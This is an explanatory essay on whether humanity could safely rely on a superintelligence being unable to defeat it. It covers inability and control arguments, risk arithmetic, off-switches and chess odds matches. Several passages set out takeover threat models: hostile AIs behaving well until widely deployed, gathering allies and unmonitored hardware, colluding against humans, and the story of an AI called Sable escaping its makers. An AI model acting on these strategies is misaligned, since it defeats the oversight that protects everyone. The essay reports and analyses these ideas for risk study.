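# Can humanity safely bet its future on a superintelligence being unable to defeat it?

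## What is the bet, and what would it mean to lose it?

A superintelligence is an AI system that is far better than the best humans at almost every mental task, including physics, programming, planning and persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the word in roughly this sense with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As of December 2026 nobody has built one, though several companies openly intend to. Supporters hope for enormous gains in medicine, science and wealth. Critics fear that such a system might turn against people, who would then be unable to stop it.

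Some of Bostrom's readers did not share the second part of that fear. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post on the book's treatment of control, quotes two of them. The reviewer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had given too little attention to ways of pulling the plug by hand, if necessary by shutting down the power station that supplies the machine. The technology writer Kevin Kelly expected engineers to reprogram any AI whose decisions people disliked. A reply like Clegg's works even if the AI is unfriendly, as long as it would lose to humans.

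### Defeat

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, uses "defeat" literally to mean that everyone is killed, enslaved or held by force. He sets aside subtler harms, such as AI manipulating people or leaving them worse informed. A slightly wider definition is more useful for judging the bet, one in which defeat means that humans are dead, enslaved or permanently deprived of control over their future. Under this definition, people who lived in comfort but could never again change how the world was run would also have been defeated.

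Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control", which can mean something much milder. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), applies the term to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company could lose control in this sense and regain it the next day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on severe cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It also distinguishes active loss of control, where an AI system undermines the measures meant to restrain it, from passive loss of control, where people come to rely on AI so heavily that they hand control over. The bet concerns the active kind, since a barrier against a hostile machine does not stop people from giving their authority away.

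### Containment, alignment and the bet itself

Bostrom divides the possible protections into two kinds. The first, capability control, limits what an AI can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world, withholding information from it, or setting hidden tests that trigger a shutdown. The second, described in the wiki entry *motivation selection method*, influences what the AI wants to do, for instance by writing its goals out directly or keeping its ambitions modest. According to John Danaher's account of the book for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom holds that either kind has to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards the AI may be too strong for anyone to impose it.

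Containment here means all the technical, physical and institutional barriers that stop an AI from doing what its operators forbid. Alignment means the AI's goals make it unwilling to harm or overpower humans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls these "option control" and "motivation control". Most safety in ordinary life combines the two. In Carlsmith's example, societies make crime difficult and also teach children that it is wrong.

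The bet is to go ahead with a superintelligence without knowing whether its goals are compatible with human survival, on the grounds that it could not defeat humanity even if they were hostile. Alignment might still turn out well, but the case for going ahead does not depend on it.

That reasoning is an inability argument, the claim that a system is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more strictly, for arguments that hold in any realistic setting, even with the AI on unmonitored servers and with plenty of computing power. If the AI is harmless only because of the measures around it, the paper calls this a control argument. Someone who takes the bet could mean either. The bold version is that a superintelligence on the loose would still lose to humanity's combined forces. The more cautious version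 is that it might win if free, but containment will keep it from getting free. The wider sense of "inability" covers both, because neither depends on the AI's goals. Both depend instead on the capability gap, meaning how far the AI exceeds the people and systems that restrain it.

Inability arguments are reasonable for weak systems. A chatbot that cannot plan more than an hour ahead will not defeat humanity. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR judged the catastrophic risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models to be low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But specialists expect the argument to stop working as systems become more capable. Clymer and colleagues think developers will rely first on inability, then on control measures, and then on evidence that the AI behaves well despite being able to do serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise treats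 inability as a starting point, because if capabilities keep growing, systems will eventually cross dangerous thresholds and developers will have to argue that those capabilities will not lead to unacceptable harm. The bet relies on inability even for a superintelligence, although the argument is best suited to weak systems.

### Two factors

The risk of defeat by a given system over a given period is the product of two probabilities:

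P(defeat) = P(it tries) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

"Tries" needs a definition, since it can sound like a claim about a machine's inner life. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, another essay by Carlsmith, offers a workable one, in which a system tries to take over if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead toward takeover. This doesn't imply that the system is conscious, and it applies whether the aim arose by accident in training or a person instructed the system to pursue it.

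Suppose there is a 10% chance that a superintelligence tries to defeat humanity and a 90% chance that it succeeds if it tries. The chance of defeat is then 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, or 9%. Halving either probability would halve the chance of defeat.

| What safety rests on | Chance it tries | Chance it succeeds if it tries | Chance of defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate trust in alignment only | 10% | 90% | 9% |
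| Moderate alignment plus good containment | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Excellent alignment only | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| Inability only | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |

The last row is the bet. Someone who declines to rely on the AI's goals has to allow that the first factor may be close to 1, so safety then depends entirely on the second factor being small. Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as an example of an acceptable ceiling on the probability of a catastrophe, but they define a catastrophe as starting at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and they want lower ceilings for worse outcomes. Even at 0.1%, an AI that was certain to try would have to fail at least 999 times in 1,000.

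The second factor also covers everything the system does over the whole period, not just one attempt. A barrier that stops 999 in 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of failing at least once against 1,000 independent attempts. Operators would presumably shut the system down after catching it a few times, so that figure is too high for attempts they notice.

The chance that an AI attempts a takeover also depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that a rational AI attempts a takeover only if it sees some realistic chance of success, and that it judges its chances reasonably accurately. Strong containment would then deter attempts as well as defeat them, but both probabilities can rise together as the capability gap widens. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but suppose for illustration that the chance of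 success rose from 1% to 90% and the chance of an attempt rose from 10% to 50%. The overall risk would rise from 0.1% to 45%, whereas a calculation that kept the chance of an attempt at 10% would give 9%. A system that waits for a good moment will mostly try when its odds are good, so its good behaviour under tight restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with a better opportunity.

Other writers divide the problem differently, which helps clarify what the bet is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. Propensity mainly affects whether a system tries to defeat humanity, and the other two mainly affect whether it succeeds. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), also by Carlsmith, argues from six premises.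 The fourth is that some systems seek power in unintended ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, and the fifth is that some of this power-seeking scales up until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. So the fourth premise, which covers trying, already includes a good deal of success.

The economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the contest earlier:

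p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that an AI which has taken over is badly aligned, and p₄ the chance that a well-aligned one nevertheless resists correction. Both terms contain p₂, so if takeover is nearly impossible, as the bet on inability requires, p(doom) is nearly zero however high p₃ and p₄ are. Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability" for the situation in which p₂ is not inherently negligible, and people stay in charge only because their efforts to restrict AI systems succeed or because the systems do not choose to seek power.

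### A loss and a ruin

Whether a bet is worth taking depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Its expected value is the average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss that pays $100 on heads and costs $40 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 40 = $30, so someone who could play it all day would be foolish to refuse. For superintelligence, if we count the benefits of success as +1 and, arbitrarily, defeat as −20, a 9% chance of defeat gives an expected value of 0.91 − 1.80 = −0.89. A 0.1% chance gives 0.999 − 0.02 = +0.979. With the same stakes, the bet can be terrible or very good depending on the probability of defeat, so it matters greatly whether the AI could win.

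Expected value can be a poor guide when a bet risks ruin, a loss from which no recovery or further bet is possible. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a game that triples the stake with probability 60% and otherwise takes all of it. Each round multiplies the gambler's average wealth by 1.8. After ten rounds the average is about 357 times the starting sum, but only because of the 0.6% chance that the gambler has won every round and has any money at all. People can learn from a reversible loss. After a plane crash, investigators find the fault and the next aircraft is safer. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) builds its framework on the same distinction, separating cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. The second group need not end in extinction and may include a world in which humans live on at the margins, but the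 outcome is locked in indefinitely. Defeat by a superintelligence belongs in this group because humanity would lose the power to try again, and so could not use the experience to design better containment.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the best AI systems are already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, and formidable in cybersecurity. Mother Jones also reported that in November one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. These abilities do not amount to superiority at almost everything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, judges that capabilities for undermining control are growing but remain insufficient for a loss of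 control. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the plausibility of such scenarios as weak on present evidence, but attributes this rating to immature tests rather than a finding that the risk is low.

Forecasts of AI progress differ widely. In early November METR found that progress at Anthropic was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI. OpenAI found only a small increase on a similar measure of its own models. Relying largely on METR's finding, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, 2026) objects that METR measured the speed of AI research, while the step from automated research to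 superintelligence may depend on things research alone cannot supply, such as data from other fields. Ramez Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*) argues that records of real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the alarming forecasts assume. Both objections have some force, but so does the record of the past 18 months, when most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

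In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a review of the revised forecasts, Zvi Mowshowitz considers superintelligence in 2027 a realistic possibility but not the baseline, and warns against plans that work on only one timetable. A containment plan that needs ten years of preparation would work only if superintelligence took at least that long to arrive.

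## Why might a superintelligence win against all of humanity?

The bold version of the bet assumes that humanity would defeat a superintelligence even with nothing to restrain it. Three arguments suggest that the superintelligence might win. The first is about better strategy and technology, the second is about numbers, and the third is about how people can predict who will win a contest without knowing how the winner will do it. Refuting one of these arguments doesn't refute the others.

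Some of the objections, if they are right, would make an AI unlikely ever to win, while others would only delay its victory. If, for illustration, the chance of defeat were 5% a year, it would add up to about 92% over 50 years. Holding the danger off for three years would lower that total only to about 91%, whereas cutting the yearly chance to 0.1% would lower it to about 5%. A delay would help mainly if people used the time to prepare defences, make the AI safer or stop building it.

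### Better strategy and technology

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a set of "cognitive superpowers". As Cold Takes summarises them, they include designing better AI, hacking software across the world, manipulating people, making a great deal of money, and inventing weapons that overpower human armies. They also include planning well enough to avoid any attempt at takeover that people might detect and stop. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to let its holder dominate the world. Together these ideas give an argument:

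1. A superintelligence would be far better than people at research, planning and persuasion, and would think much faster.
2. It could turn those abilities into a decisive strategic advantage before people recognised the threat or caught up.
3. Whoever holds such an advantage and uses it wins, even against far greater numbers.
4. So a superintelligence that tried to defeat humanity would probably succeed.

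Premise 3 is close to true by definition, so the dispute is mostly about premise 2.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that a superintelligence would win in *We'd Lose*, a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Kraus's Lawfare review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), they compare the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 meeting a modern army. They reason partly that a superintelligence could use science that humans have not yet discovered. It could also remember more, copy itself in minutes and avoid some human irrationality.

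The argument that a superintelligence might win relies heavily on its speed. In MIRI's *The Problem*, a superintelligence is at minimum comparable to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each of them would do about 190 years of thinking every week. The speed estimate is based on how much faster transistors switch than neurons fire, but a large model needs many operations to produce each word, so chip speed does not translate directly into speed of thought. Other forecasts are far lower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, expects AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will run superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027. Each copy would then do 50 years of thinking in a year. An army with a 50-year lead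 in technology would be formidable, but that gap is much smaller than the one between 1825 and now.

Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the same distinction in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, and focus on controlling the power that people give AI systems. Grace (2022) makes the argument most fully in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob can do this because of knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built up over centuries, and hardly at all because of his own intelligence. In the same way, an AI somewhat cleverer than any human would get a somewhat larger share of the technology everyone else uses,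 rather than better technology of its own. Even with John von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years.

Differences among people also suggest that intelligence has limited effects. Grace cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty matter too, and an AI might have none of them, since its earnings would go to its owners and people might treat it with suspicion. Grace adds that a similar argument would imply that large corporations are a threat to humanity, since they pursue their own goals with far more ability than any individual, but they have not taken control.

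These are good reasons to doubt that a few slightly superhuman systems would take over, but they are less reassuring about a superintelligence. Grace is discussing AI somewhat more capable than the best humans, and the story of Alice and Bob shows that a society beats an individual. If the AI consists of a million copies that share what they learn, it is more like the society. Grace's own best guess is that AI systems would easily do better than people at drawing on humanity's knowledge and at coordinating. Corporations are also easier to restrain than a superintelligence because they consist of people, who can refuse an order or go to the police.

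An AI may not have to seize much power, either. MIRI points out that a superintelligence buried underground with no human contact would be harmless but useless, and that people build AI to change things, so they give it the access it needs. Because intelligence is not the same as power, an AI is unlikely to defeat humanity while people give it little access to money, machinery and decisions. That protection weakens as they put the AI to use.

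Grace also doubts that every task leaves much room for improvement above human level. Nobody can play tic-tac-toe better than a careful adult, and AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. In a contest, though, a player only has to be better than the opponent, and Grace accepts that AI systems could probably beat humans at such tasks.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their case with a story in which an AI called Sable escapes its makers and takes over the world. Kraus answers that people could have stopped Sable at every obstacle it gets past, for instance with tighter security or more attention to warning signs. Sable is capable enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI when disaster strikes. Kraus is right to find this carelessness implausible, given that outside groups such as METR already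 assess Anthropic's models. But the argument does not depend on this one story. MIRI expects a superintelligence to prepare many approaches at once, and only one has to work, so blocking the routes people have thought of would help but not be enough.

A separate objection is that inventions need slow physical experiments. Thinking faster does not make cells grow faster. MIRI concedes the point with a comparison to shopping: a car that is 100 times faster does not get the groceries home 100 times sooner, because of traffic and the time spent in the store. If physical work takes up a share *f* of a project, and an AI does everything else *s* times faster, then

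speed-up of the whole project = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

With *f* = 10% and *s* = 10,000, the speed-up is just under 10. A project that takes humans ten years would take the AI about a year, rather than the nine hours it would take if all the work were thinking. If half the project were physical, it would still take five years.

MIRI in effect replies that *f* can shrink. Software developers at Google test several designs a day because tests are cheap, while space probe engineers plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are slow and expensive. A mind that thinks very fast could plan and simulate every project as carefully as engineers do for a space probe. It could also favour very small machinery, on which experiments run quickly. In Kraus's account, Yudkowsky and Soares add that it would extract more from existing data, design its technology to work despite remaining uncertainties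 and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. If these methods cut the physical share from 10% to 2%, the ten-year project would take about ten weeks.

Kraus grants that such methods could bring very large speed-ups but doubts that they would make the most ambitious inventions easy, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise predicts that the physical parts of research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030, though there will be strong incentives to overcome the bottleneck. Slow experiments would therefore mainly delay an AI. The delay would prevent humanity's defeat only if people noticed the AI's preparations in the meantime and could still act, and it would not protect against a plan that needs no new inventions.

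### Strength in numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent at all:

1. Whoever develops the first human-level AI will be able to run an enormous number of copies.
2. The copies can earn money and do research, which pays for more hardware and more copies, until their numbers and resources rival those of humanity.
3. A group of that size, with human-level skills and a common aim, could defeat humanity.
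4. So even human-level AIs could defeat humanity if they worked together, and superintelligent ones could do so more easily.

To illustrate premise 3, Karnofsky imagines a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though the attackers have no bodies on Earth.

The support for premise 1 is a calculation from 2022, based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computation human-level AI would need. Developing, or "training", an AI takes far more computation than running it afterwards. Karnofsky supposed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The hardware that had done the training could then run copies for a total of

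10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. They would outnumber Google's staff by more than a thousand to one and equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, even before they earned any money for more hardware.

Some of Karnofsky's assumptions are now dated. He put human-level AI around 2036, and many forecasters now expect it sooner. An earlier date implies less computation used in training, and so a smaller first population, because the number of copies rises in proportion to that computation. If human-level AI took only 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the same calculation would give about 300,000 copies. His figure for the computation needed to run each copy was also a guess, but a reasonable one. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP for each token,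 a fragment of text a little shorter than a word, and that it needs between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. Matching a human's pace on such tasks would then take between about 3 × 10¹² and 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Karnofsky's figure is near the top of that range.

Epoch AI then estimated how many human workers OpenAI's models could match on the tasks they could do at all. GPT-5 was producing around 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinks about 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million people. The software tasks suggest that AI needs more tokens than a person to do the same work, which would lower the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. So in 2025 Karnofsky's number was at the very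 top of the plausible range for one company.

The number of AI agents that could run at once is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at the same time if they were based on frontier models, or billions if they were based on efficient open models. It also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling by a factor of 13 a year. At that rate, a budget that pays for a million agents would pay for 13 million a year later. Agents could also think faster than people. AI 2027 forecasts that a single company could run about 1 million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, which would do as much thinking as 50 million people.

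However, AI agents do not yet match human workers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test in November 2026 that gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The agents would also not all have the same owner. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware in late 2025 was equivalent to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world total at more than 15 million.

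On these figures, one developer's AI probably would not rival humanity from the start, although the original calculation can suggest that it would. AI as a whole quite plausibly would within some years. Grace argues that much depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total, and how much of it goes into gaining power. AIs that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann could not take over the world, but AIs as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. If the total amount of AI thinking grew slowly over decades, people would have time to learn to deal with small grabs for power before facing large ones.

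### Switching it off, or calling on other AIs

The most common objection to the argument from numbers is Clegg's, that humans could switch the AIs off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for hostile AIs. If everyone could see that they were trying to defeat humanity, people could shut down or attack the few areas where most of the servers are. He therefore expects hostile AIs to behave well while companies keep installing more of them, and to look for human allies and for hardware outside their operators' control. There would probably be warning signs, as there are before revolutions, but revolutionaries can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

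Recognising the danger would not guarantee that humanity could shut a superintelligence down. MIRI argues that AI is likely to become more entangled with the economy, which would make shutting it down increasingly costly, and that one company's decision to stop would not stop the others. Even so, MIRI wants governments to build an international "off switch" for advanced AI projects, with registered hardware in monitored locations and a chain of command for ordering a shutdown. This is meant to halt development before a superintelligence exists, when the power to shut AI down is most useful. An off switch could still make humanity's defeat unlikely early on, while the superintelligence's copies run in a few known buildings. Once copies are running in unidentified places, or hospitals and power grids depend on them, a shutdown order might only slow the AI down.

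Other AIs might also defend humanity. Kraus suggests that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time a full superintelligence appears, and that a single system might struggle to defeat so many rivals. In Kraus's account, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if nobody knows how to steer AI systems reliably, the rivals might not side with humans and could make a deal with each other that excludes people. Karnofsky argued similarly in 2022 that a balance of power among companies doesn't help if the AIs are willing to cooperate against humans, because the conflict would then pit the resources of all the AIs against those of all the people.

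By July 2025 Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, was giving more weight to how hard it would be for AIs to cooperate with each other. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says many of the obstacles AIs face would likely come from having to coordinate across different companies. He still thinks people would be in deep trouble if almost all the AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. But he thinks that if several responsible companies had trustworthy AIs, those could detect and counter the rogue ones, and that a side with 90% of the resources usually wins.

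Of the defences raised in the objections, friendly AIs could do the most to make humanity's defeat unlikely. But depending on them means depending on AIs' goals, which the bet on inability was meant to avoid. The defence works only if most of the AIs are on the human side. Kraus is probably right that their alignment would not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion, but it would have to be good enough in most of them, and companies that train their models in similar ways could give them all the same flaw. The defenders would also have to be nearly as capable as the attacker, which is more likely if AI improves gradually than if one system suddenly pulls far ahead.

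One version of this defence needs less trust. Grace notes that a powerful AI should be compared with humans who have the best available tools, including AI tools that pursue no goals of their own. An AI that makes pictures is much faster than an artist from 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with image software. People with good tools might keep the gap small in large, slow tasks such as scientific research. But Grace expects AI agents to have a substantial advantage in strategic situations that change rapidly, and an open conflict would be one. Such tools would therefore help people preparing defences more than people already under attack.

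### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Sceptics often ask how exactly the AI would win, and then find a hole in whatever plan they hear. The last of the three arguments is about how much that should reassure anyone:

1. People can sometimes be confident that a stronger player will win even though they cannot predict its moves.
2. If they could find all the moves that a much stronger player would find, they would be as strong as that player.
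3. So they should expect to miss many of a superintelligence's winning plans, if there are any.
4. Their failure to think of such a plan is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay by Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, explains how someone can predict an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays an ordinary grandmaster. An amateur cannot predict either player's next move and would make the same guesses for both, but can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but has good reason to expect to arrive. To expect this, the visitor has to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well and knows the city.

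*Vingean uncertainty* makes the reasoning more precise with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue, which chooses each move at random, using the probabilities that a human observer would give to the moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. The observer's forecast for any single move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to do much better in the game, knowing that it selects its moves in order to win. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one whose strength the observer missed, while the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

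Failing to find a plan by which a superintelligence could defeat humanity can be weak evidence that no such plan exists. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that one exists. If human analysts would miss an existing plan 95% of the time, their failure to find one lowers that probability only to about 49%. If they would miss it only 10% of the time, the same failure lowers it to about 9%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how good people are at searching, and they are likely to be poor at finding plans that rely on science they do not have.

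The best objection to this reasoning is that it assumes there is a way to win. Kasparov cannot beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, and if he had only a king left at chess, he would lose to a beginner who knew how to finish the game. *Vingean uncertainty* accepts that superhuman play may be impossible when a situation is very simple and sufficiently closed, because people may already know the best moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a novice who cannot foresee a chess program's moves can still be sure that it will not knock over the board.

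MIRI argues that the real world has far more options than a chessboard, so people could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still miss most of them. This is a good reason to distrust a list of blocked attacks, but it doesn't prove that any of the remaining attacks would succeed. Estimating the chance of defeat requires other evidence, such as the arguments about technology and numbers, or the record of contests in which one side was much cleverer than the other. A sceptic can also point out that physical laws and shortages of materials or energy restrict an AI however clever it is. A containment plan is meant to add enough restrictions of this kind to make the AI's situation more like tic-tac-toe, where extra intelligence soon stops helping. The plan's designers would need a reason to believe that the AI has no way out, beyond their own failure to think of one.

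## What do games, history and risk studies show about beating a smarter opponent?

A superintelligence would start any conflict with fewer soldiers, less money and less machinery than humanity, and people who take the bet expect humanity's advantage to be decisive. Nobody has fought a superintelligence, so the evidence comes from games, history and risk studies. Superhuman game programs now play strong humans after giving up part of their forces. Small groups of invaders have overthrown empires. The American research institute RAND has studied whether AI could cause human extinction and what people could do about a rogue AI.

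### Chess with pieces missing

Strong chess players have long evened up games by giving "odds", which means starting without one of their pieces. Humans have no realistic chance against the best engines on level terms, so odds games show how much of a head start humans need. Most of the recent evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero ("Leela"), a free engine with special versions for odds play. Elo ratings measure players' strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 76%, counting a draw as half a win. A player needs a rating of 2500 to become a grandmaster.

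Engines became good at giving odds only recently. According to Joshi's *Search-contempt* (2025), before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes how fast that changed. In March 2024, the grandmaster David Navara won 7–3 against a fairly ordinary version of Leela that started without a knight. In December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, lost 9.5–4.5 at the same odds to a version trained for odds play.

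Later matches varied the handicap and the time allowed. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes the result of Benjamin's games, and the same forum thread records a heavy defeat for Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports two matches against Hikaru Nakamura, another of the world's best players. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds programs on home computers, also wrote up a tournament in Jerusalem (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, 2025) and a prize challenge (Leela Chess Zero, *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess*, 2026).

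| Human side | Leela starts without | Human's thinking time | Score, Leela–human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, March 2024 | a knight | fast games | 3–7 |
| Liang, December 2024 | a knight | fast games | 9.5–4.5 |
| Benjamin (rating 2473), January 2025 | a knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
| Caruana, January 2025 | a knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 8.5–0.5 |
| Nakamura, 2025 | a knight | fast games | 14–2 |
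| Nakamura, 2025 | a rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 9.5–4.5 |
| Jerusalem players (average rating 2166), November 2025 | a rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | a queen (Xiong gave up a knight) | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 14–20 |

These handicaps are large. Kaufman estimates that a missing knight is worth about three pawns, a missing rook about four and a missing queen about eight. An extra knight normally decides a game between two masters of equal strength.

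Time matters about as much as material. Before the match with an hour a side, Benjamin had played Leela at knight odds with 10 minutes a game plus 3 seconds a move. He scored about 10%, with 1 win, 14 draws and 62 losses, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024). With around seven times as long to think, he scored 56%. Leela was taking between one and two seconds a move. Time also mattered in the Jerusalem results. At rook odds, Leela performed like a player rated 2321 when humans had 90 minutes, and like one rated 2909 when leading grandmasters had three minutes. The two groups of opponents were very different, so the gap of nearly 600 points is only a rough measure of the effect of time.

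People mostly needed to avoid mistakes, and extra thinking time helped them do so. Benjamin told Kaufman that at knight odds many moves win, so the task is to overlook nothing. That is hard to keep up. In Jerusalem, nobody won at rook odds with accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess, the site that hosted the games, and some players lost with 90–92%. Kaufman estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would be evenly matched at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds.

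Part of Leela's improvement came from better assumptions about its opponent. An ordinary engine assumes that the other side will always find the best reply. When it starts a queen down, nearly every move then looks lost, and the engine has little basis for choosing the moves that would trouble a human. Joshi's method explores the opponent's replies for a limited number of steps, then freezes the estimate of how likely each reply is, mistakes included, while the engine keeps searching its own moves in full. At queen odds against a fixed opponent, ordinary search won 35% of games when it examined 800 positions a move but only 25% at 20,000, because the deeper search made the engine play more as it would against a perfect opponent. Joshi's method won 58% at 800 positions and 82% at 20,000. Against humans online, it added about 150 rating points.

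This is evidence against expecting a material lead to settle a contest. More computation did not help the ordinary engine, but the same computation helped a great deal when combined with a realistic model of human error. A superintelligence would presumably have a very good model of human error. Kaufman thinks trickery is only part of the explanation. The odds versions also avoid even exchanges, since being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4, and Kaufman expects that to work against other engines too.

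A challenge offered $300 to the first strong titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive fast games against Leela Chess Zero. Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2700, managed it, and the next best player lost 32–25. Participants found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela would usually accept a repetition of moves while it was still far behind, but draws did not help them win the prize. Someone who only had to avoid losing would have done better than these results suggest. Humanity might be in that position, since it can remain in charge without destroying every copy of a hostile AI.

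A very large material advantage does usually win. Playing with an extra queen, Benjamin scored 94% in games of about 10 minutes a side, the top score on the queen-odds leaderboard. That is crushing by most standards, but the 6% of points dropped is far more than a 0.1% ceiling on the risk would allow. A bigger head start would presumably bring the losses below that ceiling. However, nobody knows how many extra queens humanity's armies, factories and eight billion people are worth, so we can't use the matches to judge whether humanity's lead is big enough.

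Chess helps the weaker player in several ways that a real conflict would not. Both sides see the whole board, know that the game has begun and move in turn. Leela cannot hide a piece, recruit one of its opponent's or invent a new one. In a real conflict, a faster mind would also get more moves, as well as more thought per move. Other features of chess favour the machine. The odds programs had played over a million games by December 2025, so their operators could drop openings that failed, while an AI trying to take over the world could not practise against its real opponent. An AI with no control over machinery might also start at a much greater disadvantage than a missing queen.

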